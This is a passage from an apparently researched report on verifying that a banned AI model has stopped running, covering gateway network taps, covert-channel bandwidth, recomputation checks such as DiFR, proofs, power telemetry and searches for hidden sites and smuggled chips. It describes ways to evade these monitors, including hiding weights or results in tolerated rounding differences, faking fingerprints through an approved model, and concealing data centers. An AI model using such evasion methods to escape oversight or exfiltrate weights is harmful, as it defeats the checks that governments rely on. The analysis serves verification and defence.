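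The gateway can't rewrite the translation. An auditor can check that the approved model produced it, but the same model can give slightly different results on different runs, so a practical check may have to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance allows about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They describe this as a worst case and expect that repeating the computation exactly would bring the rate of hidden data close to zero.

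Cankaya's rough estimate in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* is far lower, at about 100 bits per second once the known channels are under control. A one-megabyte program would take about 22 hours to leave at that rate, but only a fifth of a second at 40 megabits per second. The note describes this uncertainty as the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the boundary would be enough on their own.

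### Guarding everything except the gateway

Taps can record only the traffic that passes through them, so an undeclared cable or a radio transmitter would defeat the gateway. In their paper, Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else prevents this. Under Cankaya's MIRI design, preventing it would require cameras, sensors or guards to continuously watch who enters the building, which devices they touch, the tap cables and the outside perimeter. The verifier's sensors would also listen for suspicious radio and sound signals, and would transmit only an alarm.

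Perfect isolation is probably impossible. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep leaks through such physical channels below a few kilobits per second. This limit would prevent anyone from sending out a large model, but they could still send a password or a short report.

Unlike location checks, which can be done remotely, the gateway requires regular on-site inspections, so a state that would not accept them could not credibly use it. The verifier must also send someone to confirm that the taps are on the right cables, and Cankaya has not yet settled how to install the taps securely or power them.

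### Cost, storage and time to deploy

The equipment for the boundary looks cheap. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs would exchange about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world, then allows for 100 times as much in case the estimate is badly wrong. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, which would cost $885,000 in total. That is roughly 0.01 percent of the cost of xAI's first Colossus data center, which was about $9.3 billion.

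Storing the plain data costs more. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens per second. With 200 bytes of packaging per token, a year's answers would take up 1,260 petabytes. Enough hard drives to hold them would cost about €22.5 million, not counting the machines to run the drives or any spare copies. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the prover could compress the data, or store only the tokens and rebuild the packaging when needed. The verifier would need 200 petabytes for the hashes if every packet had its own, but only about 1.3 petabytes if each hash covered 150 packets.

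These figures fit the MIRI paper's requirements. Cankaya wants a system that uses technology suppliers can already produce in quantity, and that operators can add to existing AI hardware for less than 10 percent of the hardware's cost, ideally less than 1 percent. An unreliable tap could cost far more than the equipment, because the site would lose its connection when the tap failed. In an example from Cankaya's research note, a group of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day.

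The MIRI paper requires that deployment take weeks or months, much less than the few years that Harack and colleagues expect. The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

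### Amodo Design's measurements

Amodo Design, the company that tested memory wiping, has also measured how fast ordinary equipment can hash network traffic. Its paper *Network Traffic Hashing* describes sending data over a 400-gigabit-per-second link to a server with a 32-core processor. The server could keep up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but none of the hash functions were fast enough for packets of 512 bytes or less. An answer sent one token at a time consists of packets of roughly 200 bytes, so this server would probably have been too slow if such packets had filled the link. Sending ten tokens per message would help by cutting the number of packets by nine-tenths.

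The two fastest kinds of hash function that Amodo tested are secure only if the prover doesn't have their secret key. But in the gateway, the prover has to repeat the calculation, which would require the key. BLAKE3, the only function tested that is secure without a secret key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

Amodo also tried a network card with its own processor, Nvidia's BlueField-3, but its built-in accelerator reached only 162 gigabits per second. The company concluded that putting a full server on every link would probably be unacceptable if a verifier had to monitor more than 10,000 links, and that some plans would need purpose-built or reprogrammable chips. This is less of a problem at the boundary, where even Cankaya's generous allowance of 60 terabits per second would fill only about 150 such links. Cankaya and colleagues already plan to use reprogrammable chips, and calculate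 that one costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second with 13 percent of its circuitry. Amodo has not yet tested that approach.

In July 2026, AI developers called for tools to pace AI development. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published afterwards, says the company is building a pilot that combines taps with repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A pilot on one rack can test whether the parts work together, but a rival state would also attack the cables, locks and inspectors. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo, in its own review of progress, graded both the secure installation of taps and physical security as "not on track."

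### Catching a reload or a hidden service

Suppose inspectors have wiped a site's machines and the operator then reloads the banned model from outside. One terabyte of weights, sent in packets of 1,500 bytes with 150 packets per hash, would produce about 4.4 million hashes. If the verifier randomly challenged one hash in a million, it would have about a 99 percent chance of challenging at least one hash from that transfer.

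The verifier would not recognize the banned model from the hash alone, because the gateway cuts files at arbitrary points and the operator might have encrypted or altered the weights. The prover would therefore have to explain what the data was. If it falsely claimed the file was an approved model, the auditing facility could compare the hashed piece with the approved file and find that they differed. The agreement would also have to bar large files that the prover can't decrypt, since any of them could be the banned model.

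Incoming traffic is less protected than outgoing traffic. Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop results from leaving, and they set no limit on how much data an operator could hide in what comes in. The gateway would still record hashes covering every incoming byte, but an auditor might examine an upload that contains hidden data and think it harmless. To confirm that a model has stayed off a site, the verifier would need stricter rules for incoming files than the paper provides.

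A hidden service for outside users would be harder to disguise. Fifty chips producing 8 billion tokens a day would send out about 1.7 terabytes if each token were sent with the usual accompanying data. The prover would have to declare that traffic as an approved model's output, and rerunning the computation could show that the declaration was false.

The same applies to a model that breaks into other countries' computers, because its commands have to leave the site. The gateway would not block an attack, but the victim's government could ask for the records from the hours when it happened. Hugging Face could have compared such records with its own log of the intrusion to help identify the model.

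Taps at the boundary would not record a reload from a drive that was already inside the site. The verifier could add taps to the internal networks, which cost more:

| Where the taps are | What they record | Share of the data center's cost, as estimated by Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the site | Requests, answers, and files entering or leaving | About 0.01% |
| Network between servers and storage | Weights and data that the servers load or save | 0.3–0.5% |
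| Optical network between AI chips | Random samples of intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

The storage taps are probably the best addition for verifying that a model has stopped, because they would record the weights as they move from shared storage to the chips. They would miss a copy on a drive inside the server, so inspectors would still have to remove or wipe those drives. Passive splitters also may not work on these faster links, because each splitter takes some of the light and the remainder may be too weak for the receiver.

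### A model used only inside the site

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway does not directly prevent covert computing, and they regard secret work with very small outputs as the main remaining risk. For example, an intelligence agency might have the banned model search for software flaws and take out only a list short enough to fit on a sheet of paper. A developer might also use the model to write training data for its successor in the same building. Nothing would then have to cross the boundary until the developer moves the successor out, perhaps months later.

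Cankaya suggests that for inference, the monitored boundary could enclose a pod of a few hundred chips rather than a whole data center. Requests to the model from staff elsewhere in the building would then pass through a tap, as would the model's weights if the pod loaded them from shared storage. However, the verifier would need more taps, and the tighter boundary would interfere with training runs that span many pods.

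Taps between the chips are less promising for this purpose. One or two servers can run a trillion-weight model, and chips that close together usually communicate over copper wires, which passive optical splitters can't tap. Cankaya expects that tapping copper would require help from the equipment makers and at least a year before manufacturing could begin. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines a simpler method, which is to cap the speed at which small groups of chips can exchange data with others. But the cap is meant to block training while allowing inference, so it would not stop a banned model from running.

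If the model and the program using its answers ran in the same pod, a tap at the pod's edge would not capture the traffic between them. The verifier's best clue might then be that the declared work was too small to explain how long the chips had been running.

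## Recomputing samples to establish which model ran

A record from the gateway shows what passed over a cable, but not which model produced it. Cankaya and colleagues leave open whether the declared work complies with the rules. A verifier could check this by recomputation: picking some of the recorded jobs at random, running the declared model on them again and comparing the results. But recomputation can show that a banned model has stopped only if the two states have first agreed which models the ban covers.

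### Which copies count as the same model

Operators often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run and produces a new file. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted three open models to whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5-32B had a different most likely next token from the original at about 14 percent of positions. Yet the other two converted models scored within two percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A government worried about what a model can do would surely count such a copy as the same model.

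Solberg's conversion includes a rotation, a mathematical step that changes the stored numbers throughout the model but leaves its calculations equivalent. An examiner who compared the two files number by number could therefore conclude that they were unrelated.

Fine-tuning (further training on new data) also changes the file. A developer could train a banned model on medical texts for a week without removing its skill at breaking into computers. An agreement would therefore have to cover anything derived from the banned model's weights.

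A new model trained on the old one's outputs is harder to classify, because it can acquire many of the same abilities without containing any of the original weights. Neither the weights nor a rerun would show where those abilities came from. The sample rules in Cankaya's draft design offer a partial solution. Developers would give an independent body hashes of every version saved during training and of the training data used between versions. If the verifier became suspicious, it could demand the data behind the hashes and look for the banned model's outputs. This would not help with models trained before the agreement or at a secret site. States could only test those models and ban them based on their abilities, regardless of their origin.

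### Why a permitted list is easier to check

To enforce a ban directly, the verifier would have to show that no version of the banned model, including versions the verifier had never seen, had done any of the site's work. With a list of permitted models, the prover has to name an approved model for every job, and the verifier only has to test that claim. If the named model could not have produced the recorded answer, the prover has broken the rule, and the verifier does not need to find out which model ran.

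As with attestation, the hard part is recognizing a disguised model when it is submitted for approval. But examiners would have the weights and would do this once per model, rather than for millions of jobs a day.

Operators would face delays, because a commercial data center may run many customers' fine-tuned models, and each would need approval before use. One common way of fine-tuning leaves the large original model unchanged and trains only a small add-on, so examiners could approve the original once and then examine only the add-ons.

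Cankaya's sample rules would require approval even for models that a developer uses only internally. Without this requirement, a developer that was supposed to stop running a model could withdraw it from customers but keep using it for research.

### Running a job again

The prover first shows in the sealed auditing facility that a stored request and answer match the hash the verifier picked. Recomputation then adds two steps:

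1. The prover supplies the approved model it says it used, the settings and the random seed. Computers in the facility hash the weights to confirm that they belong to that model.
2. The computers run the model over the whole text and compare its choice at each position with the token in the recorded answer.

Recomputing a sample requires the seed because models generate text partly at random. Software generates the random numbers from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. The prover must not pick the seed afterwards, or it could search for one that made another model's short answer look genuine.

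Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. A model that is writing has to finish each token before it starts the next, but a checker already has the full text and can process every position at once. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that this typically makes processing 3 to 10 times faster. Using the existing text also prevents a single difference from spoiling the comparison. If the checker let the model write its own answer, one different word near the start could change the rest of the text.

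### How many jobs to check

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives an example in which one record in a thousand is false. A verifier who checks 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance that all 3,200 are true is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent.

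Each draw has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a false record, whether the site has produced ten million records or ten billion. The same 3,200 checks are therefore enough for a site of any size, as long as the checks cover only a small fraction of the site's records.

The number of checks needed stays the same at larger sites only if the cheating grows in proportion to the site. Suppose a prover uses 50 chips for the banned model and reports their work as an approved model's. At a site with 10,000 chips, those chips would produce about 0.5 percent of the records, and 600 checks would give a 95 percent chance of detection. At a site with 200,000 chips, the verifier would need about 12,000 checks for the same chance. A dozen false records among a billion would almost certainly go undetected, since the verifier would have to check about 220 million records to have a 95 percent chance of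 finding one.

The chance of detecting false records also depends on how the verifier draws its sample. Servers usually process requests in batches, and Cankaya reaches a sample of 3,200 requests by checking 50 batches of 64. But all the requests in a batch normally go through the same model, so their records would tend to be all true or all false. If the false records filled whole batches, checking 50 batches would give only a 5 percent chance of detection. The verifier could avoid this by drawing each of the 3,200 requests from a different batch.

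In Cankaya's example, each request and its answer total 6,000 tokens, and the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. Rerunning all 3,200 requests would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

The same model can give different answers to the same request, even with the same seed, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests are in the batch.

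Most of these differences are tiny. But when two possible tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same request, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

Software can keep the additions in a fixed order. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results in every test on two H100 machines, with a slowdown of less than 2 percent, but no matching results between an A100 and an H100. *Verde* (2025) describes software that controls the order of operations so that different machines can produce the same results. A verifier could require such software everywhere, but operators who have tuned their own software for speed would probably object. The alternatives are to tolerate small differences or to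 record enough about each run to reproduce its rounding.

### DiFR

DiFR, which stands for "divergence from reference", is a method for tolerating small differences. At each position, a model gives every possible token a score. In the common procedure that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the seed can regenerate the noise, calculate its own totals and measure how far the recorded token falls short:

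gap = total for the verifier's top token − total for the recorded token

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, as they were more than 98 percent of the time. A small gap suggests that the two tokens were nearly tied, so rounding could have decided between them, while a large gap means that the approved model was very unlikely to choose that token. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

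Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. They could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the model stored its working memory of the conversation less precisely.

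The method was weaker when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. In that case, the verifier could not reliably detect a slight increase in the largest model's randomness setting. Missing that change would not matter much here, since the model would still be the approved one.

A completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy, because it would disagree with the approved model more often. A lightly fine-tuned copy may be harder to detect, because it could differ from the approved model only on the subject of its extra training, which a random sample of requests might rarely include. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, so their results do not show how well DiFR would detect a lightly fine-tuned copy.

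In a faster version of the check, the operator saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. But the operator could generate an answer with the banned model, feed the text through the approved one and save the approved model's fingerprints, which would then match. Comparing the tokens would expose this, because the approved model would not have produced the same words with that seed.

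### What can still hide in the tolerance

As at the gateway, any differences the verifier tolerates leave room for hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues studied an intruder who controls a company's servers and hides the model's weights in ordinary answers, a few bits at a time. A separate server reruns a random sample of answers and works out which tokens normal rounding differences could have produced at each position. To avoid suspicion, the intruder must choose from those tokens.

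For a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5 percent of the answers' capacity for hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days, at a rate of traffic that could otherwise carry it out in about a day. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. The difference matters at a site that produces billions of tokens a day.

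The same limit would apply to a banned model's results hidden in an approved model's answers. But Rinberg and colleagues assume secure logs, an honest checking server and no other way for data to leave the building. A company can try to meet those conditions to guard against an intruder, but a foreign verifier would need its own gateway, guards and checking computer because its opponent owns the building.

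### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya's paper on bit-exact verification takes the other approach and removes the tolerance. It argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. In tests with common software on Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave exactly the same numbers if these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the operator used
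- the way the operator had divided the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Cards of the same type rented from two different companies gave identical results. The results differed only with some software for compressed models that adds partial results in whatever order they finish. An agreement could forbid such software.

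Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors. In one test, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in part of a small model. This would be very useful between rivals, because a Chinese verifier could use processors made in China to check work done on Nvidia chips. By Cankaya's estimates, 3,200 checks a day would need about three server processors, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitating the rounding. Checking ten times as many records, each much longer, would take several thousand processors.

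Exact matching can also reveal a prover who adds secret requests to a declared batch, since a larger batch often changes the rounding of the declared answers. But some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. A prover could look for these cases in advance.

The imitation program covers Nvidia chips and a simpler type of model than most leading developers use, although Cankaya expects it to extend to the others. Commercial services may also be harder to reproduce than the short list of conditions suggests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a much longer list, including the order of requests and what the server had kept from earlier ones, and says that even a complete record does not guarantee an exact match.

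### Proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier skip the rerun. The prover first commits to a model's weights. It can then prove mathematically that this model gave a particular answer to a particular request. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the weights would not need to be put near the verifier's machines.

Until recently, such proofs took far too long. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days at this rate. That estimate assumes a separate pass for each new token. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) count the 803 seconds as one pass over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. Their figure is the better guide for an audit, because the answer already exists and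 one pass can cover all of it.

Since then, proofs have become much faster:

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 0.39 seconds | One A100 |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 0.023 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | 0.009 seconds | One H100 |

Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the verifier needs proofs only for its sample. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 3,200 proofs would cost about $205. They would take one GPU roughly three and a half days.

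However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and a verifier receiving 3,200 a day would have that many within a week. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and each proof checks only one token by default.

Both systems work with whole numbers. Baker and colleagues note that whole-number arithmetic is exact, so the order of addition does not change the result. The operator would also have to serve customers with the model that was converted to whole numbers, because a proof about that model does not cover answers from the original. An operator might accept that for a few approved models, but probably not for everything it runs at a busy site.

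Developers have their own reasons to want this technology, since proving which model is running could help them detect tampering by their own staff. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

### A room that neither side controls

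Until proofs mature, recomputation has to bring the weights, the customers' requests and the operator's software together in the auditing facility. Cankaya would air-gap the facility, so that it has no ordinary network connection to the outside. Each state would bring its own computers, and a third party could add more. Fast AI servers would rerun the jobs. Much simpler computers would hash the inputs, compare the results and control what leaves the facility. Only a short report in a format agreed beforehand would be let out.

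The prover would repeat the verifier's calculations, as at the gateway, so it would notice if the verifier's computer leaked secrets by encoding them in false results. Even if the prover missed this, 3,200 pass-or-fail results a day could carry at most 400 bytes. If the two computers disagreed, the third party's result could help show which was wrong. The governments would still have to decide whether a confirmed mismatch was an error or a breach.

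Nobody has to read the customers' requests to establish which model ran. But if an agreement also restricted what approved models could be used for, someone would have to judge the content. An AI model inside the room might do that and report only its conclusion, but the researchers at FAR.AI's workshop left such confidential analysis for future work.

American nuclear laboratories built devices on the same principle for warhead inspections. Brookhaven's CIVET analyzed an object's radiation on a computer with no permanent memory, so no secret measurements would remain once it was switched off. Sandia's TRIS compared the radiation with a stored measurement of a reference warhead and displayed only whether the two matched.

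Recomputation is most similar to TRIS, but uses the approved model's weights instead of a reference measurement. Both methods have the same weakness. A match means little if the host supplied a false reference, such as a fake warhead for TRIS or a renamed copy of the banned model for recomputation.

### Power and usage readings

A verifier that cannot get records or a sealed room may still be able to measure how hard the chips are working. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a detector that uses readings Nvidia's management software already provides, without looking at weights or data. Over five rounds, they tried 20 families of tricks for disguising training on nine types of GPU and improved the detector in response. It could tell with 98.2 percent accuracy whether a chip was training a model.

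*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) found that cloud companies could probably distinguish training from inference with data they already had, but largely could not tell which model a customer was running without seeing confidential code or data. Distinguishing training from inference would help enforce a ban on training, but verifying that a particular model has stopped requires knowing which model is running. Better sensors may not reveal this, because two models of the same size and design do almost the same arithmetic. A banned model and a harmless one could therefore draw almost the same power.

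*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a list of approved activity patterns, such as one for a particular model running on 128 H100s. The operator would show that its chips' activity matched a pattern on the list. If the activity looked wrong, inspectors could ask to see more. It is unclear how much a single model's pattern varies from day to day, and a list loose enough to allow for that variation might also allow the pattern of a similar banned model.

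Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from software on the prover's own machines, which a state could alter. Separate sensors on the power supply are harder to fool, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses such measurements from an H200 GPU. These readings are coarse, which may make them acceptable to a government worried about espionage.

Reruns are most useful for checking whether the records are complete, because they show how much computing each type of declared job requires. Suppose a site with 1,000 chips declares jobs that should take 21,000 chip-hours a day, but the verifier estimates from its power use that the chips were busy for 23,500. The extra 2,500 chip-hours equal about 100 chips running all day. An inefficient but honest operator could show the same gap, so the verifier would first have to learn how efficiently the site normally runs.

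## The search for copies at undeclared sites

Wipes, taps and reruns work only on machines that inspectors know about. To confirm that no copy of the model runs anywhere else, the verifier has to search a whole country, and perhaps several. The difficulty depends mostly on how much hardware a copy needs.

### How little hardware one copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the AI chips:

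chips needed = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 ÷ bytes of memory per chip

Dividing the number of bits by 8 and rounding up gives the number of bytes. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 GB at 8 bits per weight and 500 GB at 4 bits.

| Chip | Memory | Chips for one copy at 8 bits | Chips for one copy at 4 bits |
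|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 7 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 4 | 2 |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 32 | 16 |

The operator also needs some memory for the text the model is working on, and H100s usually come in servers of eight. An 8-bit copy therefore takes two H100 servers (16 chips), and a 4-bit copy takes one. The gaming cards would be slower and harder to connect, but anyone can buy them in a shop. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer GPUs are nearly as capable as AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them too.

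One copy can handle many requests at once. At Cankaya and colleagues' rate of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, 16 chips could produce almost 2.8 billion tokens a day. That would be enough for an intelligence agency, or for more than 27,000 people each using 100,000 tokens a day.

A service for ten million such people would need about 5,800 chips running at full capacity. Because demand rises and falls during the day, the operator might need twice as many, or about 12,000, which would draw about 12 megawatts (MW). The operator could spread these chips over ten towns with little loss, because running a finished model, unlike training one, does not require thousands of closely connected chips.

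Foreign officials can easily find a copy offered as a public service by signing up for it. A copy that a government uses in secret is harder to find, because it has no public customers and could run on a single rack drawing 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric cars charging at home.

### Once the weights are public

If a developer has published a model's weights, no government can confirm that the model has stopped running worldwide. The verifier would have to examine every storage device on Earth, because download counts don't include the copies people made afterwards, and an unplugged drive holding the weights uses no power and gives off no heat.

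Governments could still press hosting sites to delete the model's weights and cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would reduce casual use, but it would not affect anyone who already had the weights and a server. Controls on American chips would not reach all of these users. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes popular open-weight models already running on Chinese-made chips.

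The prospects are better for a model whose weights are still secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult, and suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely. The security has to be in place before anyone copies the weights out.

### Ten ways to look

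*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods for detecting forbidden training and forbidden data centers. A state can use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on special features in the chips. The paper also describes ways to evade most of the methods, such as building underground, setting up shell companies or putting the data center inside a power plant.

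The larger studies of 2025 kept most of this list but changed the emphasis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes mainly tracking AI chips, because few companies make them and secret data centers may be hard to find. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers as a separate problem and rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. They consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

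*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six include satellites and six include short-notice inspections. The paper then examines how small a site could get before each method failed.

### Satellites and heat

A data center looks different from other buildings mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how that difference fades as sites get smaller. The table adds the number of 16-chip copies each site could run, and a last row for a single copy:

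| Number of H100s | Power | Copies of the model | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 625 | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 62 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kW | 6 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 16 kW | 1 | Nothing unusual |

One analysis concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. That conclusion rests on one open-source image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Finding a data center in a whole country is harder than recognizing one in a sample. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million large buildings (illustrative figures), inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

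The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to discovering unknown data centers, since even a very large one may look too generic to recognize. They are much better for following construction at a known location.

The research group Epoch AI has used open sources to locate much of the world's AI computing power, without any right to inspect sites. According to its *AI data centers*, its data center explorer covered an estimated 44 percent of that power at 86 sites by September 2026. But its researchers find sites partly through the news and check them against permits and company statements, which a state hiding a data center would not supply.

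Thermal cameras might detect a site that looks ordinary in daylight. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, maps heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be enough to show useful detail at large data centers. An operator could try to hide this heat by building underground or releasing it into water.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied an extreme case of an undeclared site, a cluster on the seabed equal to 100,000 H100s. They found that thermal cameras would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better but might not show what was making the noise. The cluster would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Only 14 to 17 countries can build the hulls of full-sized submarines,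 and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables.

They consider a hidden site on land more likely, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Repairs matter much less when running a finished model, since one copy can fail without stopping the others. Microsoft left a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 percent of them failed. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts, enough for 240 H100s at 1 kilowatt each, or 15 copies of a model at 16 chips per copy. But a state could run 15 copies in an office basement for far less money.

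### Electricity records

AI chips tend to draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. A verifier with a utility's records could look for customers with that pattern, but it would find many. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A 100-kilowatt site would be hard to pick out from millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

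Electricity records would also have to come from the other state's utilities or from espionage. An on-site generator or a direct line from a power plant would keep the load out of the utility's billing records. Electricity data is therefore most useful for checking a building already under suspicion. If a supposed warehouse draws 10 MW at three in the morning, inspectors have good reason to visit.

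### Counting chips from factory to rack

A hidden site needs chips, which are easier to track than buildings because few companies can make them. One company, TSMC, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. In the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Location checks could then show whether the chip had left the country.

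Chips that customers already own are harder to track. Their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would count them and install cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest.

Time would help somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power of all AI chips in existence grew at the same rate, chips sold before tracking began would provide 40 percent of it after one year and 16 percent after two. But the number of these older chips would fall only as they wore out, and a copy of the model needs just 16 chips.

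#### What smuggling shows about the count

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so the illegal trade tests how well outsiders can count smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

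The estimate is based partly on chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It also uses reporting on dealers inside China and how much they sell. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how a chip inventory works. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 needs explaining, but it doesn't show where the chips are, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

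Customs records can also point to undeclared chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison worked because each country kept its own records. It would miss chips made domestically, and a state trying to hide its imports could falsify its own figures.

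#### A gap of 1 percent

Epoch AI's estimate implies that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppose an agreement produced an inventory that accounted for 99 percent of it:

- The missing 1 percent would equal 20,000 H100s.
- At 16 chips per copy, they could run 1,250 copies of a trillion-weight model. At 4 bits per weight, with one server per copy, they could run 2,500.
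- At half capacity, they could serve about 17 million people using 100,000 tokens a day each.

The number of copies the missing chips could run also depends on the type of chip. H100-equivalents measure speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that they leave out memory, which determines how many copies fit. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed but more memory, at 96 GB. If the missing chips were all H20s, there would be about 133,000 of them, enough for more than 8,000 copies, though each copy would run more slowly.

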